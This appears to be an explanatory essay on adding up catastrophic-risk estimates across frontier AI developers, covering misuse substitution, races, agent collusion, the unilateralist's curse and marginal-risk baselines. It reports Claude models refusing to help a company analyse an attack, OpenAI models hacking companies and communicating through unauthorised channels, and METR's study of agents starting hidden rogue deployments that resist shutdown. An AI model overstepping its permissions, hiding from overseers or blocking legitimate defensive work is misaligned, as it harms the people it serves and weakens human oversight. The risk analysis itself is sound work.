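Public goods, such as flood protection, benefit a whole community whoever pays for them, and they can have a similar structure. Economists had traditionally assumed that the amount available is the sum of what each member provides. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described other rules. Under a weakest-link rule, the amount available is the smallest individual contribution. If each household on a river maintains its own stretch of flood wall, the water comes in over the lowest stretch, however high the neighbours build. Under a best-shot rule, the amount available is the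 largest individual contribution. The discovery of the fault at Irregular was close to a best-shot case, since one developer's search was enough to alert the others.

Protection against misuse is close to a weakest-link good. Suppose five developers offer equally capable models. Four have safeguards that stop 99% of malicious users, and the fifth's stop only 80%. The share of malicious users who get help depends on which model they choose.

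| What malicious users do | Share who get help |
|---|---|
| Each picks one model at random | 4.8% |
| Each goes to the least protected model | 20% |
| Each tries all five, and the safeguards fail independently | 23% |

If the four careful developers improved their safeguards from 99% to 99.9%, the share among users who try everything would fall only from 23% to 20%. If the fifth developer instead improved from 80% to 90%, the share would fall to 14%. The least careful developer can therefore improve public safety more by halving its failures than the other four can by cutting theirs tenfold.

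Substitution also makes each developer's own figure a poor guide to its effect on the total. Suppose that the same small group of attackers accounts for the whole 0.9% at each of the five developers, because each developer estimated its risk as if its model were the only one available. If the group makes one attack with one model, the total is 0.9%, well below the 4.4% for independent risks. If one developer then improves its safeguards and cuts its figure to 0.1%, the group uses another model and the total stays at 0.9%. If one developer instead lets its risk rise to 3%, the group uses that developer's model and the total rises to 3%.

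The defender in the Hugging Face attack provided one clear case of substitution. BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that Hugging Face first asked Anthropic's Claude models to help analyse the attack, but they refused because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one, so the company turned to a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. An attacker who was refused could switch in the same way. But Hugging Face is an expert user that works with many models, so its switch is weak evidence of how often ordinary criminals would manage to do the same.

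A model's danger depends on its capability as well as its safeguards, so the least protected model is not always the most dangerous. Suppose a frontier model would give an attacker a 10% chance of success, but its safeguards let only 2% of attackers through. An attacker who relies on it succeeds 0.2% of the time. An older model, whose weights anyone can download, has no safeguards but gives only a 0.1% chance, so the frontier model is still the attacker's better choice. If its developer tightens the safeguards so that only 0.5% of attackers get through, the chance of success with that model falls to 0.05%. Attackers then switch to the older model and succeed 0.1% of the time. The tighter safeguards halve the risk to society, although the developer's own risk estimate falls by three quarters.

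### Races and incentives

Developers' risks interact when the presence of one developer or model changes the danger from another. The total risk can then exceed the sum of the risks that developers would find by assessing themselves separately. For example, a developer that fears losing to its rivals may take fewer precautions than it would without them.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, set by chance between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in disaster. In the model,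 only the winning team can cause a disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When the maximum capability µ is large, differences in skill usually decide the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

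Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things change:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Each extra win is worth s × e, because the team replaces a rival's success with its own.
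- If it wins anyway, it is more likely to cause a disaster. This costs ε × 1/n.

At equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so se/µ = 1/n. The safety level is therefore µ/(en), and the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). If µ is at least en, every team takes full precautions and the risk is zero.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases where each team knows its own capability and where every team knows everyone's. With µ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

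| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities raises the risk here because a leading team that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut precautions. Adding teams also raises the risk in this example, but it can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With µ = 6 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

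In this model, assessing each team separately can miss the risk that competition creates. When five teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', each has a 20% chance of winning and a 60% chance of causing disaster if it wins, so each contributes 12 percentage points to the total risk. Only one team can win, so the total is exactly the sum of the five contributions, 60%. But a team with no rivals would take full precautions, so if an assessor examined each team as though it were alone, the five risks would add up to zero.

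These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows the real values of µ and e, and the model assumes that the teams face no laws and that each chooses its safety level only once. It also assumes a single winner, whereas several developers offer frontier models at the same time and any of them could cause a disaster. The direction of the effect is more useful than the percentages. A developer's risk is partly a response to its rivals, so a developer limit that was realistic with two competitors may be harder to keep with five.

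The Irregular incidents are consistent with this. Lahav blamed time pressure as well as human error, and Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation. Neither says that competition between developers caused the hurry.

Precautions can also fail without a race, if one party's carelessness makes another's precautions less worthwhile. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) analyses this problem, starting with airlines. An airline can screen its own passengers' bags for bombs, but a bomb may still arrive in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't screen.

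Suppose, with invented numbers, that screening bags costs an airline 90 and an explosion costs it 1,000. An airline that doesn't screen has a 10% chance of an explosion from its own bags. If a second airline doesn't screen, bags transferred from it add a separate 20% chance. If the second airline does screen, the first saves an expected 100 by screening too, which is more than the 90 it spends. If the second doesn't, the first airline's screening helps only in the 80% of cases where a transferred bag would not have destroyed the plane anyway. Its expected saving then falls to 80, which is less than screening costs.

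There are therefore two equilibria, one where both airlines screen and one where neither does. With ten other airlines that don't screen, the expected saving from screening would be only about 11. Kunreuther and Heal find more generally that, for a wide range of costs and risks, either everyone invests in protection or no one does. They also find that in some situations the incentive to invest approaches zero as the number of unprotected parties grows.

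The argument relies on the fact that a plane can explode only once. In *You Only Die Once*, Heal and Kunreuther (2003) extend it to other one-time events whose risk depends on what others do. Human extinction is one such event. From a developer's point of view, a disaster that leads governments to shut down the whole industry is another. A developer that expects a rival to cause one has less to gain from its own precautions. The same five developers could then settle into equilibria with very different total risks. If each ran a risk of 0.9% when all were careful and 3% when none were, the total, assuming independent risks, would be 4.4% in the careful equilibrium and 14% in the careless one. In the 2002 working paper, Kunreuther and Heal conclude that moving everyone to the careful equilibrium takes regulation, taxation or coordination through bodies such as industry associations.

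### Interacting agents

AI agents can also create risks together that none poses alone. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts such failures into three groups. In miscoordination, agents with compatible goals fail to act together, as when two self-driving cars swerve the same way. In conflict, the agents' goals clash. In collusion, agents cooperate in ways that harm other people. Contributing factors include differences in what agents know, networks through which a fault can spread, and groups that develop abilities or goals that no member has.

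One case study examines the danger that pricing software at German petrol stations will collude. Two competing stations' programs may each learn that cutting prices provokes an immediate response, and settle on high prices without any agreement between the owners. An inspector who tested either program by itself would find an ordinary pricing tool. The harm is higher fuel prices, which is far from a catastrophe, but separate risk assessments of the two programs would miss it.

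Risks from interactions between developers' agents need their own term in the combination formula. Suppose each of five developers poses a 0.9% risk of catastrophe a year, and interactions between their agents add an independent 1% risk. The total is then 1 − 0.991^5 × 0.99, or 5.4%. This exceeds the sum of the developers' own figures, 4.5%, which would be the upper bound without the interaction risk. The extra term may also grow faster than the number of developers, because the number of pairs whose agents could interact rises from ten with five developers to 45 with ten.

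Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a single system that can match people across most intellectual work. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) argue that it may first appear as a "patchwork" of less capable agents with complementary skills. Together, the agents could do things that none of them could do alone, just as a company can build an aircraft that no single employee could. They might work as members of one organisation or trade with each other in a market where prices carry information between them.

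Capability thresholds would work badly for a patchwork of agents from different developers, because developers apply them to one model at a time. A dangerous project might require planning, programming and the ability to deceive people. If three developers each release an agent that is excellent at a different one of these skills and mediocre at the others, every agent could stay below its developer's threshold while the three together exceeded it. No developer would then have a reason to add safeguards. Tomašev and colleagues propose several layers of protection that govern the interactions between agents as well as the agents themselves.

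This argument is still hypothetical, but the Hugging Face incident partly supports it, since OpenAI reports that its models communicated through unauthorised channels during the attack. All of those models belonged to OpenAI, so one developer could in principle have tested them together. When the agents come from several developers, no single developer controls them all, so somebody else would have to run that test.

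### The rule that fits each threat

One developer's models can pose several kinds of threat, and the risks combine differently for each kind. The rules below give the chance of at least one catastrophe. "Loss of control" means an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and people cannot stop it.

| Threat | Rule of combination | When the rule changes |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | Use the formula for independent risks, and count each common cause once | If accidents at several developers coincide and make each other worse, use expected harm as well |
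| Misuse | Use the risk from the model that is most useful to attackers after safeguards | If attackers try many models, use the formula for independent risks; if they combine help from several models, add a separate term |
| Loss of control | Use the formula for independent risks, and count flaws in shared training methods once | If only the first developer to build a powerful system can cause the disaster, use the winner's risk, including the effect of the race |
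| Interacting agents | Add a separate term for the group to the developers' own risks | If one developer controls all the agents and tests them together, include the term in that developer's risk |

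## Estimating the risk of one developer and of the whole industry

The calculations so far treated each developer's risk as known, but developers can only estimate it. When a developer reports a risk just under its threshold, the true risk may be far below the threshold or several times above it.

Developers decide whether to release a model based on their own estimates of its risk. Those that overestimate the risk hold their models back, while those that underestimate it go ahead, so released models come disproportionately from developers whose estimates were too low. The errors therefore don't cancel out across developers, as they roughly would if every model were released regardless of its estimated risk.

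### How a risky model passes

In the running example, each developer may run a risk of at most 1% a year, and the limit for all developers combined is 2%. Suppose five developers each have a model whose true risk, with its safeguards, is 2% a year. That is above the limit for a single developer, so none of them should release their model.

Each developer's estimate is as likely to be above the true risk of 2% as below it, and the typical error is a factor of three, so about two thirds of estimates fall between 0.67% and 6%. The logarithm of the estimate follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of ln 3. A model wrongly passes if its estimate is below 1%. On a log scale, 1% is ln 2 / ln 3, or 0.63, standard deviations below the mean, so a model wrongly passes about 26% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five developers hold back is 0.736^5, or 22%,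 so at least one of the five models wrongly passes 78% of the time.

| Typical error in an estimate | One developer wrongly passes | At least one of five wrongly passes |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.5 | 4% | 20% |
| Factor of 2 | 16% | 58% |
| Factor of 3 | 26% | 78% |
| Factor of 10 | 38% | 91% |

The developers that pass also report misleading figures, typically about 0.6%. If three pass with that figure, an outsider who adds up their reports gets 1.8%, which is within the total limit, but the true risks add up to 6%.

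The same thing happens, less severely, when many of the models are safe. Suppose there are 100 models, half with a true risk of 0.5% and half with 2%. About 37 of the safer models pass and 13 of the riskier ones. The average published estimate for these 50 models is 0.45%, which is half their average true risk of 0.9%, even though nobody favoured low estimates.

A factor of three may be optimistic for AI. In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent weeks with Anthropic's internal data estimating how much faster the developer was improving its models. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's central estimate was about twice the earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The top of that range is more than double the bottom, and the speed of progress is surely easier to measure than the chance of a catastrophe. *AI R&D-relevant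 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

Even deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold can require judgement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

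### Why estimates may lean low

A limit gives developers a reason to produce low estimates, and they can do so without lying. Suppose a developer whose estimate is above 1% looks for mistakes, repeats the work and uses the new result, while a developer whose estimate is below 1% stops there. If the second estimate is independent of the first, a developer wrongly passes 46% of the time instead of 26%. The chance that at least one of the five wrongly passes rises from 78% to 95%, the same as for ten developers that each estimate once.

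Collman, Rogero and Brewer make a stronger accusation in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They wrote it for a Machine Intelligence Research Institute series, though not on the institute's behalf, and they consider disaster the most likely result of building superhuman AI. They argue that competition pushes developers to avoid honest assessments, because a high risk figure would put off investors and lead policymakers to ask whether frontier developers should exist at all. They base this suspicion on those incentives and on gaps in five developers' frameworks. They do not show that any developer lowered a figure, which would be hard to show because the frameworks contain no figures.

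Their point about testing is stronger. A test reveals only the abilities that the testers manage to bring out, and later users may bring out more, so its result is a lower bound on what the model can do. A developer that treats the result as an upper bound will tend to underestimate the risk. If all five developers make that mistake, their estimates will all tend to be too low, and averaging them does not correct the error.

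### The unilateralist's curse

The effect of independent errors is called the unilateralist's curse, a term from outside AI. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who can each take an action that affects everybody. Each person acts if they judge that the action would do more good than harm. If it would in fact do more harm than good, it takes only one person's misjudgement for the harm to happen. A larger group is more likely to include someone who misjudges.

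One of their examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have introduced them in the mid-nineteenth century, and in 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two. He reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm, but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

In the paper's model, an action has a true value V, which is negative if the action is harmful. Each of N people estimates V with an independent random error. F(x) is the probability that an error is no greater than x. One person wrongly sees a harmful action as beneficial if the error exceeds −V, which has probability p = 1 − F(−V). The chance that at least one of them does so is:

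1 − (1 − p)^N

The combination formula applies to mistakes as well as catastrophes. If the harm is as large as a typical error in estimating it, one person misjudges it 16% of the time, and there is about a 50% chance that at least one person in a group of four does.

Everyone in the model wants to do good, and their estimates are right on average. But whoever has the most optimistic estimate decides what happens, and the most optimistic of five estimates is usually too optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues compare this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overvalued the goods. Developers also have commercial reasons to release, which the model leaves out.

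The paper assumes that the action's value depends only on whether somebody takes it, not on who or how many do. This fits misuse fairly well when the models are similar, since an attacker needs only one of them. If a single release creates the whole 2% risk and further releases add nothing, the public's risk is 78% of 2%, or 1.6% a year. With only one developer it would be 0.5%. The assumption fits accidents less well, because every release adds its own risk. About 1.3 of the five developers release on average, so the expected number of catastrophes is 0.026 a year, more than the 0.02 that corresponds to the total limit.

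Developers' errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because they use similar tests and sometimes the same contractors. The next table shows what happens when all five developers have part of their error in common. The shares in the table are shares of the variance of the errors.

| Share of the error common to all five | At least one wrongly passes | All five wrongly pass | Average number that pass |
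|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 0.1% | 1.3 |
| Half | 59% | 4% | 1.3 |
| All | 26% | 26% | 1.3 |

Common errors weaken the unilateralist's curse, because if five developers always make the same mistakes, the chance that at least one of them errs is no higher than for a single developer. As with a common cause, the average number of mistakes stays the same, but they happen together. If one developer goes ahead by mistake while four hold back, the four have evidence that could warn it, but if all five go ahead, none of them has that evidence.

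### What sharing information would change

If the five developers pool their estimates and release only when the pooled estimate is below 1%, independent errors largely cancel. They could also vote, or each could apply a stricter limit without consulting the others. The table compares these rules for five models with a true risk of 2%, which nobody should release, and for five with a true risk of 0.5%, which are within the limit. All errors are independent, and the pooled estimate is the geometric mean, which suits errors that multiply.

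| Rule | Chance of any release at a true risk of 2% | Chance of any release at a true risk of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone with a limit of 1% | 78% | over 99% |
| Each decides alone with a limit of 0.36% | 26% | 91% |
| A majority must find the risk below 1% | 12% | 88% |
| The pooled estimate must be below 1% | 8% | 92% |
| All five must find the risk below 1% | 0.1% | 22% |

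Pooling cuts the chance of a wrong release by about 90% and still lets most acceptable models through. Unanimity is a bad rule here because any single pessimist can block a model, so the group rejects acceptable models 78% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the curse in reverse and give vetoes in the UN Security Council as an example.

Of these remedies, only a stricter limit needs no communication. Developers who know how many others face the same decision can ask how high the risk probably is if their own estimate is the lowest. In one version of the paper's model, the best rule for two people is to act only if the estimated benefit exceeds 0.54 times the typical error, while for four people it must exceed 1 times the typical error. By this reasoning, a risk limit that was sensible for two developers would be too lax for four, even if each developer's model and safeguards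 stayed the same.

But pooling the developers' estimates reduces only the errors that differ between them. If half the error is common to all five, the pooled estimate wrongly passes 21% of the time, not much better than the 26% for one developer alone. For example, if all five have missed the same way of misusing their models, pooling their estimates will not reveal it.

Sharing information also has practical limits. Bostrom and colleagues note that people may still disagree after a full exchange, and that the information may be dangerous to pass on. But holding back until a group has decided can work. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend research with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and the moratorium held until participants at the Asilomar conference agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

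A vote among frontier AI developers would be biased because it would exclude people who considered the technology too dangerous to build. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people cannot take an action only because they thought it was a bad idea and so never acquired the means.

Bostrom and colleagues also raise an objection to their own proposal, which is that much progress came from people who ignored their peers. The colleagues of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would presumably have voted against the leak. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on this objection. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that acting alone may have done good in the past because it offset a strong pressure to conform. The case for acting alone is weak for the release of frontier models,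 because developers face commercial pressure to release and so there is no excess of caution to offset. A group can also reverse a mistaken decision to hold a model back, but not a decision to publish its weights.

### Twelve frameworks and their missing tolerances

Pooling risk estimates requires written estimates and a limit to compare them with. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* examined developers' progress on both. In it, researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, graded the frameworks of the twelve developers that had published one after the 2024 summit in Seoul.

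The researchers scored each framework on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Scores for each criterion ranged from 0%, if the framework didn't mention it, to 100%. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher first scored three of the groups and another scored the fourth, then two more checked all 780 scores for consistency.

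The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A developer that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%, so developers could make up much of the shortfall with existing methods. For analysing and evaluating risks, though, those best practices would score only 39%, the lowest of the four groups.

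Every developer scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept. For one of the criteria, a developer could earn credit without a numerical limit by describing in words a scenario it would not accept.

The grades measure written frameworks, not safety. A developer may do more or less than it writes down, and a framework could earn credit for a threshold set far too high. The scores also involve judgement, and SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. They do not cover later revisions, such as Anthropic's policy of February 2026. These limitations matter little for the result on tolerances, because an outsider cannot use a company's unpublished tolerance to work out the total risk.

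Risk tolerances stated in words cannot be added together. Suppose five developers each call their risk of catastrophe "very unlikely". One reader may take this to mean 0.1% a year and another 5%. If the risks are independent, the combined risk is 0.5% a year on the first reading and 23% on the second.

The uncertainty grows when a developer's argument has several steps. Misalignment, for example, means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive as "very unlikely", and the catastrophic harm it could do as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If "very unlikely" means between 1% and 5%, and "somewhat likely" means between 55% and 75%, the chance of unmitigated harm is between 0.25% and 2.25%. These ranges are invented but reasonable, and under them the risk could be above or below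 a 1% limit.

Collman and colleagues argue that developers should publish numerical risk estimates with their uncertainty, as NASA does for catastrophic failures, even when the estimates are guesses. A poor estimate can mislead, and Ziosi and colleagues find that frontier AI risk management still lacks a stable scientific consensus. But a developer that decides a risk is acceptable has already guessed how large it is, and publishing that guess lets others compare it with their own.

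### METR's industry-wide assessment

METR has come closest to assessing the industry as a whole. Its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) set a goal of regularly judging whether the frontier AI industry "in aggregate" poses a significant near-term risk from loss of control. METR planned to assess each developer as a whole, rather than one model at a time, and combine the results into a public assessment of the industry.

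A pilot followed within months. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. Each developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the unedited reasoning the models write before answering. Each also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each developer, agreed with each on which unpublished facts could be made public, and then wrote the public report.

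METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It looked at what the agents could do, whether they might try, and whether the safeguards would stop them. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small rogue deployment but could not make it highly robust. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) explains that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected the situation to worsen within months.

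The participants could not veto the public report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier arrangements. But a developer could leave the pilot for any reason, without announcement, until it had approved the use of its unpublished information. This allows the same kind of selection as a release decision. If developers with worrying results are more likely to leave, the industry looks safer than it is. Four participants stayed, and outsiders cannot tell whether any others left.

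METR acknowledges other compromises. It mentioned redactions only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. According to METR's *Featured Research* page, it takes no payment for this work, but developers give it access to their models and free use of them. It depends on their goodwill for both.

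The published summary gives one verdict on "internal agents" at all four developers, with no probability for any one developer or for the four combined, so nobody could compare it with a total limit of 2% a year. A finding that agents at all four could not yet sustain a large rogue deployment is still useful, because it puts a bound on one kind of danger across a good part of the industry.

METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026 but had published no second industry-wide report by late November. Its newer risk assessments cover only Anthropic, and their terms of access and publication vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it removed nothing. In October, Anthropic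 gave six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams and the right to publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

Confidentiality can limit the evidence published with any estimate of total risk. In a separate study in November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the assessors could state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that METR's own team disagreed on some points. Anthropic's reason for removing the evidence is understandable,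 and it would apply with more force to a report that included evidence from several rivals. An industry-wide assessor may have to see everything and publish only the combined result.

### What a real total would need

The table sets METR's published summary against what an assessor would need to calculate a total.

| A total needs | What the 2026 pilot had | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| The same harms for every developer | One danger, rogue deployments by internal agents | Misuse, other accidents and harm from publicly available models |
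| The same period | The same four weeks for all four developers | A figure for a year, and regular repeats |
| The same unit | A verdict in words | A probability or an expected amount of harm |
| Every relevant developer | Four developers | All the others |
| Shared causes counted once | One verdict on all four developers' agents | An estimate of how much of the risk the developers have in common |
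| Stated uncertainty | Words such as "plausibly" | A range, and whether the developers' errors are shared |

Developers without a published framework may be the hardest to include in the estimate. SaferAI's researchers list six that promised a framework at Seoul but had not published one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither promised nor published one. An assessor could test any models these developers make available, but would have to guess at their internal safeguards. Leaving these developers out assumes that their risk is zero, which could be the worst assumption in the estimate for misuse, because attackers can choose the least protected model.

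The last row of the table affects the result more than it appears to. Suppose five developers each report a best guess of 0.9% a year, and each true risk is equally likely to be a third of that (0.3%) or three times that (2.7%). The best guesses add up to 4.5%, but each developer's expected risk is 1.5%, the average of 0.3% and 2.7%, so the expected total is 7.5%. When an estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same factor, the expected risk is above the best guess, because tripling a risk adds more than dividing it by three takes away.

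The chance that the true total is within the 2% limit depends on how the errors are related. The total is within the limit only if all five developers have the lower risk, since four at 0.3% and one at 2.7% already add up to 3.9%. If the errors are independent, the chance of that is 1 in 32. If one mistaken assumption lies behind all five guesses, the chance is 1 in 2, and otherwise the total is 13.5%. Reporting only the 4.5% would hide that the total could be within the limit or as high as 13.5%.

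## Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Calculating aggregate risk requires knowing how much risk each developer runs. Several developers instead estimate marginal risk, which is how much risk a model adds to the risk that already exists. The total of the two is the absolute risk. If the chance of a deadly biological attack is 0.8% a year before a release and 0.9% after it, the absolute risk is 0.9% and the marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points.

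Marginal risk is usually easier to measure. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that an assessor can compare two situations without knowing the probability of disaster in either. For example, an experiment can show that novices do better with a model than with a search engine, although nobody knows how many people would attempt an attack.

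Koessler and colleagues usually prefer marginal risk for existing dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks. They would state the increase as an amount, not a percentage, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. For dangers that only AI can create, such as a model escaping its developer's control, there is no existing risk to subtract.

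Marginal risk also affects which dangers developers examine. The Frontier Model Forum considers safety frameworks especially valuable where a model creates "heightened marginal risk" rather than just providing a similarly effective alternative to existing tools.

### How the baseline changes the answer

Marginal risk depends on the baseline, which is the situation the assessor compares the new model with. Suppose attackers always use whichever tool helps them most after safeguards. Their yearly chance of success is 0.1% without AI and 0.9% with the new model. The table, which again uses invented numbers, shows how much risk the model adds under four baselines.

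| Baseline | Risk in the baseline | Risk the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| A world without AI | 0.1% | 0.8 points |
| The developer's own earlier model | 0.5% | 0.4 points |
| Competitors' current models | 0.8% | 0.1 points |
| The models competitors will probably release soon | 1.2% | None |

If the developer limit allows an added 0.2 points, the model fails against the first two baselines and passes against the others, even though its capabilities and safeguards are the same in every row.

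Each baseline measures something different. Comparing a model with a world without AI shows how much AI has raised the risk. Comparing it with the developer's earlier model shows whether the upgrade is more dangerous than what it replaces. The UK AI Security Institute made this kind of comparison between an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its predecessor. Comparing a model with competitors' current models shows what one release changes if everyone else carries on as before, but not what would happen if all the developers held back together.

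Koessler and colleagues note that the right baseline is unclear for many AI risks. They warn that if the baseline includes models that competitors are expected to release, each developer might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

For example, suppose the risk is 0.9% a year and five developers have each finished a model. Releasing one or more of these models would raise the risk to 1.2%. No developer may release a model that adds more than 0.2 percentage points. If each developer expects the others to hold back, it estimates that its own model would add 0.3 points, so nobody releases and the risk stays at 0.9%. If each expects at least one other to release, it estimates that its own model would add nothing, so all five release and the risk rises to 1.2%. Both expectations are self-fulfilling, and every developer stays within the limit in both cases.

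### A moving baseline

A baseline that includes everything already on the market rises with each release. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 0.5% a year, and a rule lets each new model add at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk just before its release. Five developers each release a model every two months, and every model adds exactly 0.1 points.

| Time since the start | Releases so far | Chance of a catastrophe per year |
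|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5% |
| 6 months | 15 | 2.0% |
| 1 year | 30 | 3.5% |
| 3 years | 90 | 9.5% |
| 10 years | 300 | 30.5% |

The total reaches the 2% limit of the running example after six months and keeps climbing, although no developer breaks the rule. Because the total is a probability, its only upper limit is 100%. If the rule limited added expected harm instead, the total would have no upper limit. Better defences could offset some of the increase, but the rule doesn't require anyone to wait for them.

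A developer can also pass the test by taking smaller steps. A model that would add 0.3 points fails, but the developer can release two intermediate models first, so that each of the three adds 0.1 points. The final model and the total risk are the same. A limit on how much risk each developer may add per year would prevent this, but it would only slow the rise in total risk. If each of the five could add 0.1 points a year, the total would reach 2% after three years. With ten developers, it would take half as long.

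A fixed baseline works better because competitors' later releases cannot move it. Anthropic uses one in its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, where it asks whether a well-funded team with the model could do work that would otherwise require one of a few world-leading specialists. Anthropic's example of "otherwise" is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

But a fixed baseline limits total risk only if the combined effect of all developers' models is measured against it. Suppose the limit is one percentage point above the 2023 level. If the limit applies to all models together, total risk can rise by at most one point. If each of five developers counts only its own models, and the risks are independent, the total can rise by almost five points.

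### What developers' policies allow

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors. The table compares four, using the latest version of each that is quoted here.

| Developer and date of policy | How a competitor's model can matter | Conditions |
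|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | It can help justify going ahead when the industry's risk is high | Anthropic must explain the comparison, and its board and trust must approve if the argument plays a major role |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI can lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable ones | The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it and stay more protective than the competitor |
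| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Google DeepMind can adjust its security levels | Public models with weaker security must have similar capabilities |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model counts as a critical risk only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model" | The same test applies to each threat |

Anthropic's policy has the strictest rules on disclosure. For each threat, Anthropic's Risk Reports must include an analysis of the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. Anthropic must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if Anthropic adds little to the total. If it judges the industry's absolute risk to be high and defends its decision partly by citing its marginal risk, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'. It must also explain the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and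 encourage regulation.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve these reports. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, must also approve. This makes the marginal-risk argument harder to use quietly, but it doesn't cap the risk. Anthropic itself decides whether the industry's risk is high enough for these extra duties to apply.

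The policy defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that Anthropic's risks are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Those risks are unavoidable for Anthropic acting alone, but all the developers together, or a government, could remove them.

Meta's test has a more basic flaw. Suppose two developers release equally dangerous models on the same day, and either model would be enough for an attack. Removing just one model would not prevent the attack, because the attacker could use the other. Neither model is therefore a critical risk under the test, even though the attack would be impossible if neither had been released.

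Microsoft's framework also compares models with tools already available, including models whose weights anyone can download. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticised the framework for making Microsoft's risk assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate.

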